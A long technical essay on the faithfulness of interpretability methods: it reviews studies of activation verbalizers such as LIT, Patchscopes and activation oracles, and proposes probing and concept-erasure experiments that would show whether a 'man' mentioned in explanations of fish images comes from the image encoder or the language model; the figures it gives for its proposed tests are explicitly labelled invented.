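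Studies of ordinary pictures offer some support for the more favourable reading. In *VLind-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. They first checked that each model recognised the main object and could accept the unusual claim when it was also given in text. Models with larger language models relied less on the text prior. However, those pictures clearly contradict the prior, whereas a steered blank image may provide only weak evidence, and a prior matters most when evidence is weak. The largest Gemma model was also the one that described a nonexistent bird.

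Larger models also tend to do better at visual tasks in general. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared the three Gemma 3 sizes on many types of question. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in only 26 of 666 comparisons. The improvement in steering explanations may therefore reflect general ability, but a larger model is not guaranteed to do better on every kind of detail. In one category of economics questions with pictures, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 27-billion-parameter one by 39 percentage points.

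A more specific test would use only SAE features whose main object is named correctly by all three sizes of language model, and count how often each model adds a companion. If larger models added "man" more often for the same fish vector, the encoder could not explain the increase.

### Turning the vector into a picture

Another option is to leave out the language model. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) strengthen or weaken an SAE feature in a real photograph, then use a decoder to turn the altered vectors back into a picture. The images that most activated one feature suggested it could represent pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that it represented colour.

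To test whether such pictures help, they asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict which of two new photographs would activate an SAE feature more. These are the results for the encoder DINOv3:

| Evidence given to GPT-5.6 Terra | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and altered pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
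| All three | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The altered pictures helped with birds but not with ImageNet. Ordinary photographs in which the SAE feature was barely active helped more in both cases. For an SAE feature that activates on anglers with their catch, photographs of fish alone and of people alone would provide similar contrast.

The decoder can also add associations of its own, because it has learned what pictures usually look like. When Gu and colleagues checked how the SAE features for individual patches responded to the changes, only 64.4% of the responses were in the intended direction. A visible change therefore needs the same kind of check as a word in a text explanation, including a comparison with random vectors.

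## PersonaQA: testing a language model's reading of facts it does not know

The same confound arises when the explained model is itself a language model. Text models make it easier to study, because researchers can teach the explained model a fact and keep it from the verbalizer, the language model that puts the explained model's activations into words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) did this with facts about invented people in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call the explained model the target, and ask whether a verbalizer reports what the target has learned or only what the verbalizer would have guessed by itself.

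### Two ways to read an activation

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no training. It runs the target on a text and copies the activation vector at one position and layer. The verbalizer, often another copy of the same model, then receives a different prompt, such as "The capital of X is". The copied vector replaces the verbalizer's own vector at X, and the verbalizer completes the sentence. If the vector came from the word "France", the answer should be "Paris".

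But the vector may represent only France, in which case "Paris" comes from the verbalizer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information. They also treat Merullo and colleagues' captioning system as an instance of their framework, with an image model as the target.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, instead train the verbalizer. In their method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. The target processes a text that begins with an instruction, for example to adopt a certain personality. The copy receives the resulting activations and learns to answer questions about the instruction. Pan and colleagues compare this to training vision-language models on questions about images.

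Li and colleagues tested both methods on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 (Llama 3 below) and Ministral. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in its first 20 tokens. LIT received the activations from every position in the text and gave one answer. Patchscopes received a single vector, but the researchers inserted it at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn and counted the question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the right word.

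### A baseline without activations

Earlier papers had evaluated these methods on simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target might process a phrase about the back of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer would then have to name the official currency. Li and colleagues added a baseline that receives the phrase and the question as ordinary text, without any activations. These are the results for Llama 3:

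| Fact | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 82% | 79% | 31% |
| Country of a dish | 58% | 45% | 21% |
| Athlete's position | 59% | 66% | 41% |
| Athlete's sport | 76% | 84% | 73% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 32% |
| Constellation of a star | 43% | 41% | 28% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 38% |

For Ministral, the text-only baseline averaged 68% and LIT 61%.

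Li and colleagues argue that the verbalizers should have beaten the baseline if they conveyed privileged information, meaning information available only from inside the target. However, the target and the baseline were the same model, so the target had no facts that the baseline lacked. A perfectly faithful verbalizer would also have scored about 64%. This benchmark therefore cannot distinguish a faithful reading from a well-informed guess, so the result does not show that LIT guesses.

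### Recovering the text from the activations

A verbalizer could also answer by inferring the target's input text and then using its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested whether activations contain enough information for this by training separate models on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations.

With the activations from every position, the reconstruction model reproduced the text almost word for word. It scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. With a single activation, the best score was 13, although the output often kept the structure of the original. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The vector apparently encoded a move to a sports stadium, and the reconstruction model filled in a plausible name.

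An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. With text from all positions, it averaged 64%, the same as LIT, and did better in four of the six categories, though only slightly in some. With text from a single activation, it averaged 31%, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. When both methods used only one layer, LIT was still ahead on athletes' positions (68% against 58%) and sports (83% against 76%), which contradicts the paper's claim that reconstruction always does better in that setting.

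These results show that a verbalizer could rely on recovered text, but not that it does. The method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) relies on recovered text by design. One model converts the activations into text, and another answers questions from that text without receiving the activations. People can inspect the intermediate text, but the answering model can still add details that aren't in it, such as a man when the text is about fish.

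### People who do not exist

PersonaQA is a set of 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. Li and colleagues trained targets on 500 short biographies and interviews for each person. The verbalizers never received these texts.

PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the stereotype of the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. The shuffled version gives him someone else's attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. The last version replaces both names and attributes with fictional ones, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria, whose favourite sport is Zephyrball.

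The target received only "My name is", followed by the name, and the verbalizer had to supply the attribute. For countries, with Llama 3, the results were:

| Version of PersonaQA | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fictional names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT scored twice as high as the text-only baseline in the first row, but the shuffled version shows that it was not reading the target's knowledge. LIT's advantage may come from its training in giving short answers, because the baseline often failed to reach an answer within 20 tokens. The pattern is stronger with Ministral. Its text-only baseline named 3% of the countries in the original version, while LIT named 100%, but LIT's score fell to 1% after shuffling and 0% in the fictional version. An input-only baseline can therefore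 be too weak, and giving the two models different knowledge is a better control.

Li and colleagues also checked what LIT produced instead of the shuffled facts. They scored its answers about the target trained on those facts against the original, stereotyped attributes. LIT gave the stereotyped country 94% of the time, so it had evidently recovered the name and inferred the rest from it.

The activations may not have contained the country at all. The Llama 3 target had learned the fictional facts, since it completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" correctly 86% of the time. But it may retrieve the country only when the text requires it, and "My name is" does not. The 3% and 0% could then reflect missing information more than a failure to read the activations. The 94% would still be a serious error, because a faithful verbalizer should not confidently report a country that the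 target's activations don't represent.

### The reverse test and the role of chance

To find out whether the activations contained the facts, Li and colleagues built a larger fictional set with 200 people and at most ten values for each attribute. They trained a linear probe on the target's activations for 160 people and tested it on the other 40. They also trained the verbalizer on many of the fictional facts, so that its training data would at least include words like "Zephyrball", and tested it on people who were not in that data.

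In the reversed experiment, the target was an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on facts about the fictional people, while the verbalizer had. A verbalizer that only translated the target's activations should score zero.

| Attribute | Probe | LIT, target trained on the facts | LIT, reverse test | Patchscopes, target trained on the facts | Patchscopes, reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
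| Country | 18% | 20% | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Food | 38% | 25% | 45% | 35% | 38% |
| Drink | 30% | 33% | 28% | 33% | 34% |
| Music genre | 20% | 23% | 23% | 47% | 42% |
| Sport | 25% | 15% | 26% | 34% | 35% |
| Board game | 20% | 28% | 28% | 43% | 50% |

The reverse scores are far from zero, so the verbalizers produced fictional facts that the target could not have supplied. Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizers draw on their own knowledge. This seems broadly right, but some of the scores may reflect lucky guesses more than knowledge about particular people.

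With ten equally common values, random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The probe got 18% of the countries right, or seven of 40, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten. The target could state only 20% of the countries in this larger set, so there was little for the probe to detect. The probe's 38% for food is well above 10%, but the paper doesn't report how common each value was. If a third of the people shared one favourite food, always naming it would score 33%. The probe may also have missed information, since it learned from only 160 examples of 4,096 numbers each. The probe results are therefore weak evidence that the activations contained the facts.

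Patchscopes' scoring rule makes chance much more important. If each output has a probability p of containing the right word, and the 32 outputs are independent, the probability that at least one is correct is:

1 − (1 − p)^32

The chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 48% if p is 2% and 97% if p is 10%. Outputs from neighbouring layers are probably similar, which would lower these figures. Even so, the 50% for board games in the reverse test could be due almost entirely to having 32 attempts.

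Li and colleagues measured this effect on the shuffled set by asking an ordinary Llama 3 each question 32 times without activations, and counting a question as correct if any of the answers was right. This text-only baseline scored 19% on favourite sports and 19% on board games, compared with 24% and 27% for Patchscopes. With one attempt, it had scored 3% and 0%.

LIT's reverse scores are more informative because LIT gives only one answer. Its 12% for countries is close to chance, but its 45% for food is harder to attribute to chance. On average, LIT scored 24% when the target had learned the facts and 27% when it had not, so there is no sign that the target's knowledge helped. This comparison is confounded, though, because the reverse test used names that the verbalizer had learned. A better test would change only the target and keep the verbalizer and the people the same.

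### Small models, question answering and newer verbalizers

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small models and relied mainly on question answering. They also tried a task in which Patchscopes completed a list of names and descriptions. With an ordinary Llama 3 as the verbalizer, accuracy was 1 to 3% whether or not the target had learned the shuffled facts. When both models had learned them, it was 19 to 35%. They do not report the case in which only the verbalizer had learned the facts, which would show whether its knowledge alone is enough to raise accuracy.

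The results may also reflect LIT's training more than verbalizers in general. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a broader set of about a million examples. The set included LIT's questions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and a task of predicting the words before or after an activation.

The reported PersonaQA results use a remade version of the dataset, because the original was not public. The remade version has 100 people with shuffled attributes. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the full training. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although more varied training made no clear difference to its accuracy.

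These scores are better than LIT's on the shuffled version, but the datasets differ. Many values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always answering with one of those values would score 3 to 5%, and always answering with a popular sport might score more. Applying the same oracle to a target that had never learned the biographies would show how much of the 14% comes from guessing. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the targets' knowledge was fragile. The targets answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%.

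Tests with secret words provide stronger evidence for the oracles. Researchers fine-tuned models to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not learned which word belonged to which model.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a control with another kind of verbalizer, trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, received the same text, and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each. The text and the verbalizer were the same each time, so neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the difference.

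Even in tests with secret words, an answer can be correct only because the describing model often gives that answer regardless of what it is describing. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked how often descriptions of one fine-tuned model mentioned another model's secret word. This was rare for most words, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different word. "Book" is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, just as "man" is weak evidence in a word cloud for fish.

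Oracles do much worse on some other tasks. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) collected 54 short pieces of text that a model had written both when its prompt was complete and when the prompt lacked a necessary fact. The text was the same in both cases, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer for both prompts in 53 of the 54 cases. When the prompt was complete, it wrongly answered that something was missing 59% of the time.

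In another test, an oracle answered questions about topics that Chinese models censor. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more without activations than with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, responded by using better training data and activations from several layers. The oracle's score for avoiding hallucination rose to about 85%, though they still report frequent hallucinations. The oracle also became better at distinguishing identical words from different contexts. In an early trial, a model given the preceding text instead of the activations performed about as well as the oracle, but they do not consider this strong evidence.

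Newer verbalizers can therefore report some facts that they never learned themselves, which LIT failed to do in PersonaQA. But they do so unreliably, and an answer's fluency does not show whether it is correct.

### From names to fish

A verbalizer that recovers only the name "Mohammad Aziz" can add the country "Pakistan" from its own weights. In the same way, a verbalizer explaining an image model can recover only "fish" and add "man" from its weights.

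The reconstruction experiment has no exact counterpart for an image encoder, because an image encoder has no text input to recover. The closest equivalent of the text-only baseline is a caption that mentions only the fish, like "A picture of the beach" in the sandcastle test. As with Llama 3, if the language model said "man" equally often with the caption and with the image features, that would not prove that the features add nothing, because an encoder that associates fish with men would also lead the model to say "man".

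PersonaQA is also harder than most image explanation tasks, because the country is not in the target's input and the target has to add it from its weights. A man in a photograph is part of the input, and the reconstruction results show that activations can convey the input in great detail. LIT's failure on shuffled facts therefore gives little reason to doubt a description of a man who is clearly visible. The failure matters more when the photograph shows no man and the question is whether the encoder has learned to associate fish with men.

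The translator is another difference between these experiments and image explanation methods. In most of the experiments, the verbalizer was a copy of the target or a closely related model. When Ministral was trained with LIT to read Llama 3's activations, accuracy on currencies fell from 79% to 0%. The language model in an image explanation method always has to read a different kind of network, and it depends on a translator trained on captions. A test with mismatched knowledge would therefore have to keep the association out of those captions as well as the language model.

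TExplain's experiment with apples and cats came close to this, but the test pictures contained apples, so the word "apple" could just describe what was visible. The equivalent of PersonaQA would use a picture of a cat without an apple.

Researchers can also look for cases where two models already differ. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a language model's own activations reveal more about the correctness of its answers than another model's activations do. On questions where the models disagreed, the model's own activations revealed more for factual knowledge but not for mathematics. Rock beauties, which ImageNet almost never shows with a human face, may provide a similar mismatch between an image encoder and a language model. Planting an unusual pairing in an image encoder would be a cleaner test, because the researchers would know what the encoder could have learned.

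## A controlled test of the man and fish association

TExplain's word cloud for fish prominently featured "man". The evidence so far does not settle whether the word came from the pictures, the encoder, the translator or the language model, but a controlled experiment could. The design below is a proposal, although researchers have used most of its parts for other purposes. The results given for it are invented to show how one would interpret real ones.

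### Four kinds of picture

The experiment needs equal numbers of four kinds of picture: a man with a fish, a fish alone, a man alone, and neither. The background, lighting and camera angle should match within each set of four. The simplest way is to put a fish on a table, photograph it with and without a man beside it, then take the fish away and repeat both photographs. These pictures leave out the pose in which an angler holds up the catch, so one might add real fishing photographs and edit the man out.

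An encoder can register that a picture has been edited. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) selected 83 pictures in which an alteration had barely affected the answers of one vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. Probes on the encoders of six vision-language models could still tell the altered pictures from the originals 72 to 79% of the time. A probe that compares fish pictures with the man edited out to unedited pictures of men and fish could therefore learn to detect the editing instead of the man. To prevent this, one can also edit the pictures that keep the man, removing something of similar size from them.

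Suppose the explanation method mentions a man in 40% of its sentences about pictures of a fish alone and in 5% of its sentences about pictures with neither a man nor a fish. Neither set of pictures shows a man, so the 35-point difference must arise in the encoder, the translator or the language model. Editing the pictures cannot narrow down the source further. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many vision-language models repeat their answer to an optical illusion after an edit that should change it. The paper lists tangled visual features, language priors and weak links between components among the possible reasons.

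### A probe that never sees a fish in training

The next step is to train a probe for "man" on the encoder's features. The probe could learn from ordinary fishing photographs that fish are evidence of a man, which is the association under test, so it should be trained only on pictures of a man without a fish and pictures with neither. The trained probe then scores the pictures of a fish without a man. If these score higher than the pictures with neither, the encoder's features for fish partly resemble its features for men.

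A higher score could have another cause, such as wet scales that look a little like skin. Comparing tench with rock beauties is a useful check, because people in ImageNet often pose with tench but almost never appear with rock beauties. If an encoder learned the association from ImageNet, the score should be higher for tench. The probe must also be able to separate a man with a fish from a fish alone, or a low score for fish is only weak evidence against the association.

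Even a probe with the right training pictures may succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify a word's part of speech from the vector a language model had computed for it. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The vectors contain no information about these random labels except through the identity of the word, so a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

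| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the vectors. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to prevent memorising, did not reliably raise selectivity.

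Pictures have no vocabulary of recurring words, so the control task needs something else that recurs, such as location. One could give each location a random label, "yes" or "no", and test whether the probe predicts it for new pictures of the same location. Chandhok and colleagues used a simpler control, in which they shuffled the labels at random. If every picture gets its own random label, any probe should score at chance on new pictures, so this control can reveal mistakes in the procedure but gives little evidence about whether the probe memorises.

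*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task used to measure selectivity is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that simple memorising solves it best. High selectivity also doesn't rule out a correlated cue. A probe that detects boots instead of men would still be highly selective, so the matched pictures remain necessary.

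### Probing one stage after another

The same probe, trained afresh each time, can also read the translator's output and the layers of the language model. Several studies have done this, mostly to find out where a vision-language model loses information that its encoder had. Chandhok and colleagues compared such probes with the model's written answers, with these results for LLaVA-1.5:

| Task | Encoder | Translator | Language model's output | Written answer |
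|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC) | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Counting up to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |

For birds and dogs, the information is still present after the translator but is largely lost in the language model. Probes have an advantage over written answers because they are trained on the task, but a probe on the language model's output still did badly. The researchers suspect the cause is a lack of suitable training examples, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds.

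*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss with four encoders attached to the same language model. In one task, the model had to find the point in a second photograph that matched a marked point in the first. Comparing DINOv2's features directly gave the right answer 81.9% of the time. The vision-language model built on DINOv2 was right 17.0% of the time, less than the 25.1% it scored with a blank image. The information remained readable in the translator and in most layers of the language model. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned each of the three components separately, with the same number of adjustable weights, fine-tuning the language model helped most on the majority of tasks. As with NoLan, this improvement does not prove that the language model caused the loss.

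The studies disagree about spatial relations. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that encoders represent them poorly, because their probes reached only about 50% with four possible answers. *Sophon* (2026) reports 83 to 85% for direction at the encoder, and 35 to 55% for the answers of open models built on the same encoders. Both the tasks and the probes differ. Chandhok and colleagues averaged the vectors of all patches, which discards much of the information about where things are. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a failed probe on averaged features does not prove that the original patches lack the information. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) instead uses a small convolutional probe, which preserves the positions of the patches. Averaging could also hide evidence for "man", since a hand at the edge of a photograph may affect only a few of 577 vectors.

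In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for such imperfect probes when they studied wrong answers about colour, material and shape. Their probe detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. They then added noise to the object to estimate how often the probe would detect evidence that was not there, which gave lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds depend on an assumption about how well noise imitates missing evidence. The probe also reads the image vectors through the language model's vocabulary, so "encoded" here means available inside the language model, not necessarily in the encoder's output.

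All these studies look for information that the encoder has and the answer lacks. The concern with "man" is the reverse, that the text contains a word the encoder may never have supplied. The test should therefore find the earliest stage at which pictures of a fish alone score higher for "man" than empty scenes do. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) offers a suitable method, applying the same kind of linear probe to the encoder, to the language model's image positions and to its text positions. If the score first rises at the text positions, the language model probably added the man.

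### Erasing "man" from the features

A higher score at the encoder would still not show that the association reaches the text. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) gave vision-language models two pictures of abstract shapes and asked which shape in the second matched a marked shape in the first. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, while a probe on the vector from which it produces its answer was right 64% of the time. Removing the part of the vector that the probe used changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, no more than removing random parts did. The vector therefore held information that the model did not use, at least at the layer probed.

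The test therefore needs to remove "man" from the encoder's features and generate the text again. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method for this, least-squares concept erasure. For a yes-or-no concept, it changes a feature vector x as follows:

erased x = x − s(x) × d

s(x) = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

Here d is the average feature vector of pictures with a man minus that of pictures without one, μ is the average over all pictures, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. s(x) measures how far a picture lies from the average in the direction of "man". Dividing by the covariance gives less weight to features that vary a lot for other reasons. After the edit, pictures with and without a man have the same average features, and the paper proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at telling them apart. Among all linear edits with this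 property, LEACE changes the features least.

The formula gives every picture the average amount of "man". If half the pictures show a man, then after erasure a picture of an empty pier would contain half of what a man adds. For this test, one should measure s(x) from the average of the pictures without a man instead of from μ. This adds the same constant to every picture, so the guarantee still holds.

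The choice of pictures used to fit the eraser matters more. Suppose the features are two numbers. A man adds 1 to the second number. A fish adds 1 to the first and, because the encoder associates fish with men, 0.4 to the second. The table shows what three erasers would leave. Half of the ordinary photographs show a fish, and a man appears in 90% of those and in 10% of the others.

| Picture (all values invented) | Before | Fitted on ordinary photographs | Fitted on all four groups | Fitted on pictures without fish |
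|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Fish alone | 1, 0.4 | 1, 0.4 | 1, 0.4 | 1, 0 |
| Man alone | 0, 1 | −0.8, −0.32 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Man and fish | 1, 1.4 | 0.2, 0.08 | 1, 0.4 | 1, 0 |

When the eraser is fitted on ordinary photographs, d contains much of the difference that a fish makes, so the eraser removes most of the fish from pictures that show both a man and a fish. Fitting it on all four groups in equal numbers avoids this, but the eraser then learns to discount the 0.4 that comes with every fish. It removes visible men perfectly but leaves the association intact, so the experiment would wrongly suggest that the association does not come from the encoder. Only the eraser fitted on pictures without fish removes the association and preserves the fish.

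He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied the same difficulty in chest X-rays. Of the images with a chest tube, 88% also showed a pneumothorax (air around the lung), compared with 11% of those without a tube. They prove that when two concepts are associated, an eraser such as LEACE must either lose the linear signal for the other concept or leave traces of the erased concept among images that share the other. In their data, tubes could still be detected after erasure among images with the same diagnosis. They address this by fitting the eraser within each diagnosis, which protects the diagnosis but deliberately keeps whatever it implies about the tube. In the fish experiment, this method would preserve the association between man and fish that the experiment should remove.

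TExplain's translator receives 443,136 numbers for each picture, which is too many for one covariance matrix, but one could fit a separate eraser at each position. LEACE requires that no single number be correlated with the label, so meeting this condition at every position meets it for the whole set. However, the erasers are fitted on pictures without fish, so the guarantee covers only those pictures. A new probe should check whether the erasers also remove information about the man when a picture shows both. A second probe, and a count of how often the text still mentions a fish, would show whether information about the fish remains.

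If the fish information survives the erasure and the share of sentences about a fish alone that mention "man" falls only from 40% to 38%, the association probably arises after the encoder. If the share falls to 6%, the encoder carried the association. Erasing a random direction of the same size should leave the share near 40%. With 200 pictures and a standard deviation of 15 points in the change per picture, the standard error is 15/√200, or about 1.1 points, so a 2-point fall could easily be noise.

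An intermediate result is harder to divide. A fall to 22% covers about half the distance from 40% to 5% in percentage points, but only a third in log-odds. Log-odds are the better scale because prior and evidence add up on that scale, but the split is still exact only if the sources do not interact.

Linear erasure can also miss information. For example, a feature could be active when a picture contains either a man or a fish but not both. Over the four groups, its average is the same with and without a man, so a linear eraser does not change it. But anyone who knows the feature's value and whether there is a fish can infer whether there is a man. TExplain's translator is linear, but its language model is not and could combine such clues. LEACE conjectures that no practical method can remove every nonlinear trace without damaging the rest, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data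 arose.

### Changing the text side

If "man" remains after erasure, it could come from the translator or the language model. Replacing the language model would not rule it out as the source, because similar models share many associations.

A better test is to start each sentence with "a fish" and supply the features of a randomly chosen scene with neither man nor fish. Without fish features, associations between fish and men in the encoder and translator can't produce the word "man". If "man" follows as often as before, the language model is enough to produce it. The mismatch between words and picture may affect the text, so it helps to repeat the test with the average features of all the empty scenes. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) used other stand-ins for image vectors, including zeros, random vectors rescaled to a realistic size and blank pictures. A result that holds for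 several stand-ins is less likely to depend on one odd input.

One could test the translator by retraining it on captions that mention men equally often with and without fish. If the explanations then mention "man" less often, the original translator may still not be at fault, because the new one can learn to compensate for a bias in the encoder or the language model. If the encoder adds a little "man" to every fish, the new translator can learn to subtract it, because that makes the balanced captions more probable. If the language model tends to write "man" after "fish", the new translator can learn to signal that no man is present.

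Removing all fish from the translator's training data avoids this, because the translator then cannot learn the pairing or a correction for it. It may also fail to name the fish, so the sentences should again begin with "a fish". Its output for unfamiliar features could be poor, as it was for DeViL's translator when it received a single layer for the first time. One should first check that the translator works for other animals that were missing from its training data.

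If only one source is responsible, the tests should give these results:

| Source of "man" (all values invented) | Fish alone | Probe on fish alone | "Man" erased | "A fish" with features of an empty scene | Translator trained without fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 5% | low | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Encoder | 40% | raised | 6% | 5% | 38% |
| Translator | 40% | low | 38% | 5% | 6% |
| Language model | 40% | low | 38% | 38% | 38% |

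If the picture is the source, the text mentions a man only when one is visible, so the share is low from the start. The last column also protects against incomplete erasure. The probe and the eraser could both miss a nonlinear association in the encoder, which would then look like a fault in the translator. But retraining the translator would remove only a pairing in the translator itself, so an association in the encoder would remain.

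### When either source is enough

The table is based on the assumption that the association has a single source, but fishing photographs and captions about fishing both pair men with fish. The encoder and the language model may each have learned the association well enough to produce "man" even if the other had not learned it. Testing this requires removing the association from both. For the language model, this could mean further training on text in which men are equally common with and without fish.

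| Share of sentences with "man" (all values invented) | Original language model | Language model trained on balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 40% | 37% |
| "Man" erased | 38% | 6% |

Changing either component alone would suggest that it hardly matters, so the test must change both together to show that both matter. The translator could be a third sufficient source of the association, which would make eight combinations to test.

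Takishita and colleagues, who found that a language model can compensate for weakened image features, saw a similar pattern. They tested whether LLaVA's image vectors still identified parts of objects, such as a cat's ear, after isolating the part's patches from the rest of the picture. Doing this in the language model alone made little difference, but identification collapsed when they did it in the encoder as well. A test of the language model alone would have made its processing of the surroundings seem unimportant.

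### Whether the classifier uses the man

None of this shows that the man affects the category. For that, one erases "man" and measures the classifier's score for a fish class such as "tench". If the last layer is linear, the effect follows from its weights:

change in the tench score = −s(x) × (w · d)

Here w contains the layer's weights for "tench". Suppose w · d is 0.5 in the earlier example. Erasure then lowers the score by 0.7 for a tench with a man, where s(x) is 1.4, and by 0.2 for a tench alone, where s(x) is 0.4. If w · d is zero, the direction of "man" doesn't affect the score, even if the explanation mentions a man every time. This can easily happen in a vision transformer, where the classification layer usually receives one vector while TExplain's translator receives all 577.

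Erasing "man" only at the last layer may be too late. An early layer can detect fingers and a later one can turn them into evidence for "tench", after which erasing "man" changes nothing. The eraser should therefore act at every layer. LEACE describes how to fit an eraser to each layer in order, which is necessary because each erasure changes the features that the next layer receives.

The paper tried this on language models by erasing information about parts of speech. For LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older, less precise eraser raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech. A drop in the tench score could be exaggerated in the same way if the eraser damages "fish". The random directions, the check on the fish and the comparison with rock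 beauties are therefore as necessary here as they are for the text.

### Planting a pairing

The experiment so far has to infer what the encoder learned, but one can also decide this in advance by training an encoder on a pairing that captions lack. Suppose every fish in its training pictures has an open umbrella beside it. A second encoder is trained on the same number of umbrellas, spread evenly over all the categories. An explanation method then describes the features both encoders produce for pictures of fish without umbrellas. If "umbrella" is common only in the descriptions for the first encoder, the method has reported an association that the captions could not have supplied. This is the image counterpart of PersonaQA, in which Li and colleagues supplied the explained model with facts that the verbalizer lacked.

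If the explanation does not mention umbrellas, the method may not be at fault. A classifier can learn that an umbrella indicates a fish without representing an umbrella whenever a picture contains a fish. A probe for umbrellas, trained on pictures without fish, would help show whether the classifier represents an umbrella when given a picture of a fish. Repeating the test with weaker pairings would also be useful, since few natural associations hold in every picture.

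The reverse test plants the pairing in the translator's captions instead, and shows how often the method reports an association that the encoder does not have. The two tests together could produce a table like this one:

| Share of sentences with "umbrella" (all values invented) | Ordinary captions | Captions that pair fish with umbrellas |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on the pairing | 30% | 55% |
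| Encoder trained without it | 2% | 45% |

The results differ between both rows and columns, whereas a faithful method's results would differ only between rows. With ordinary captions, a sentence that mentions an umbrella is 15 times as likely if the encoder learned the pairing. With captions that contain the pairing, it is only 1.2 times as likely, so mentioning an umbrella is almost no evidence of what the encoder learned. "Man" in an explanation of a fish is closer to the second case, because people who write captions for fishing photographs mention the man too.
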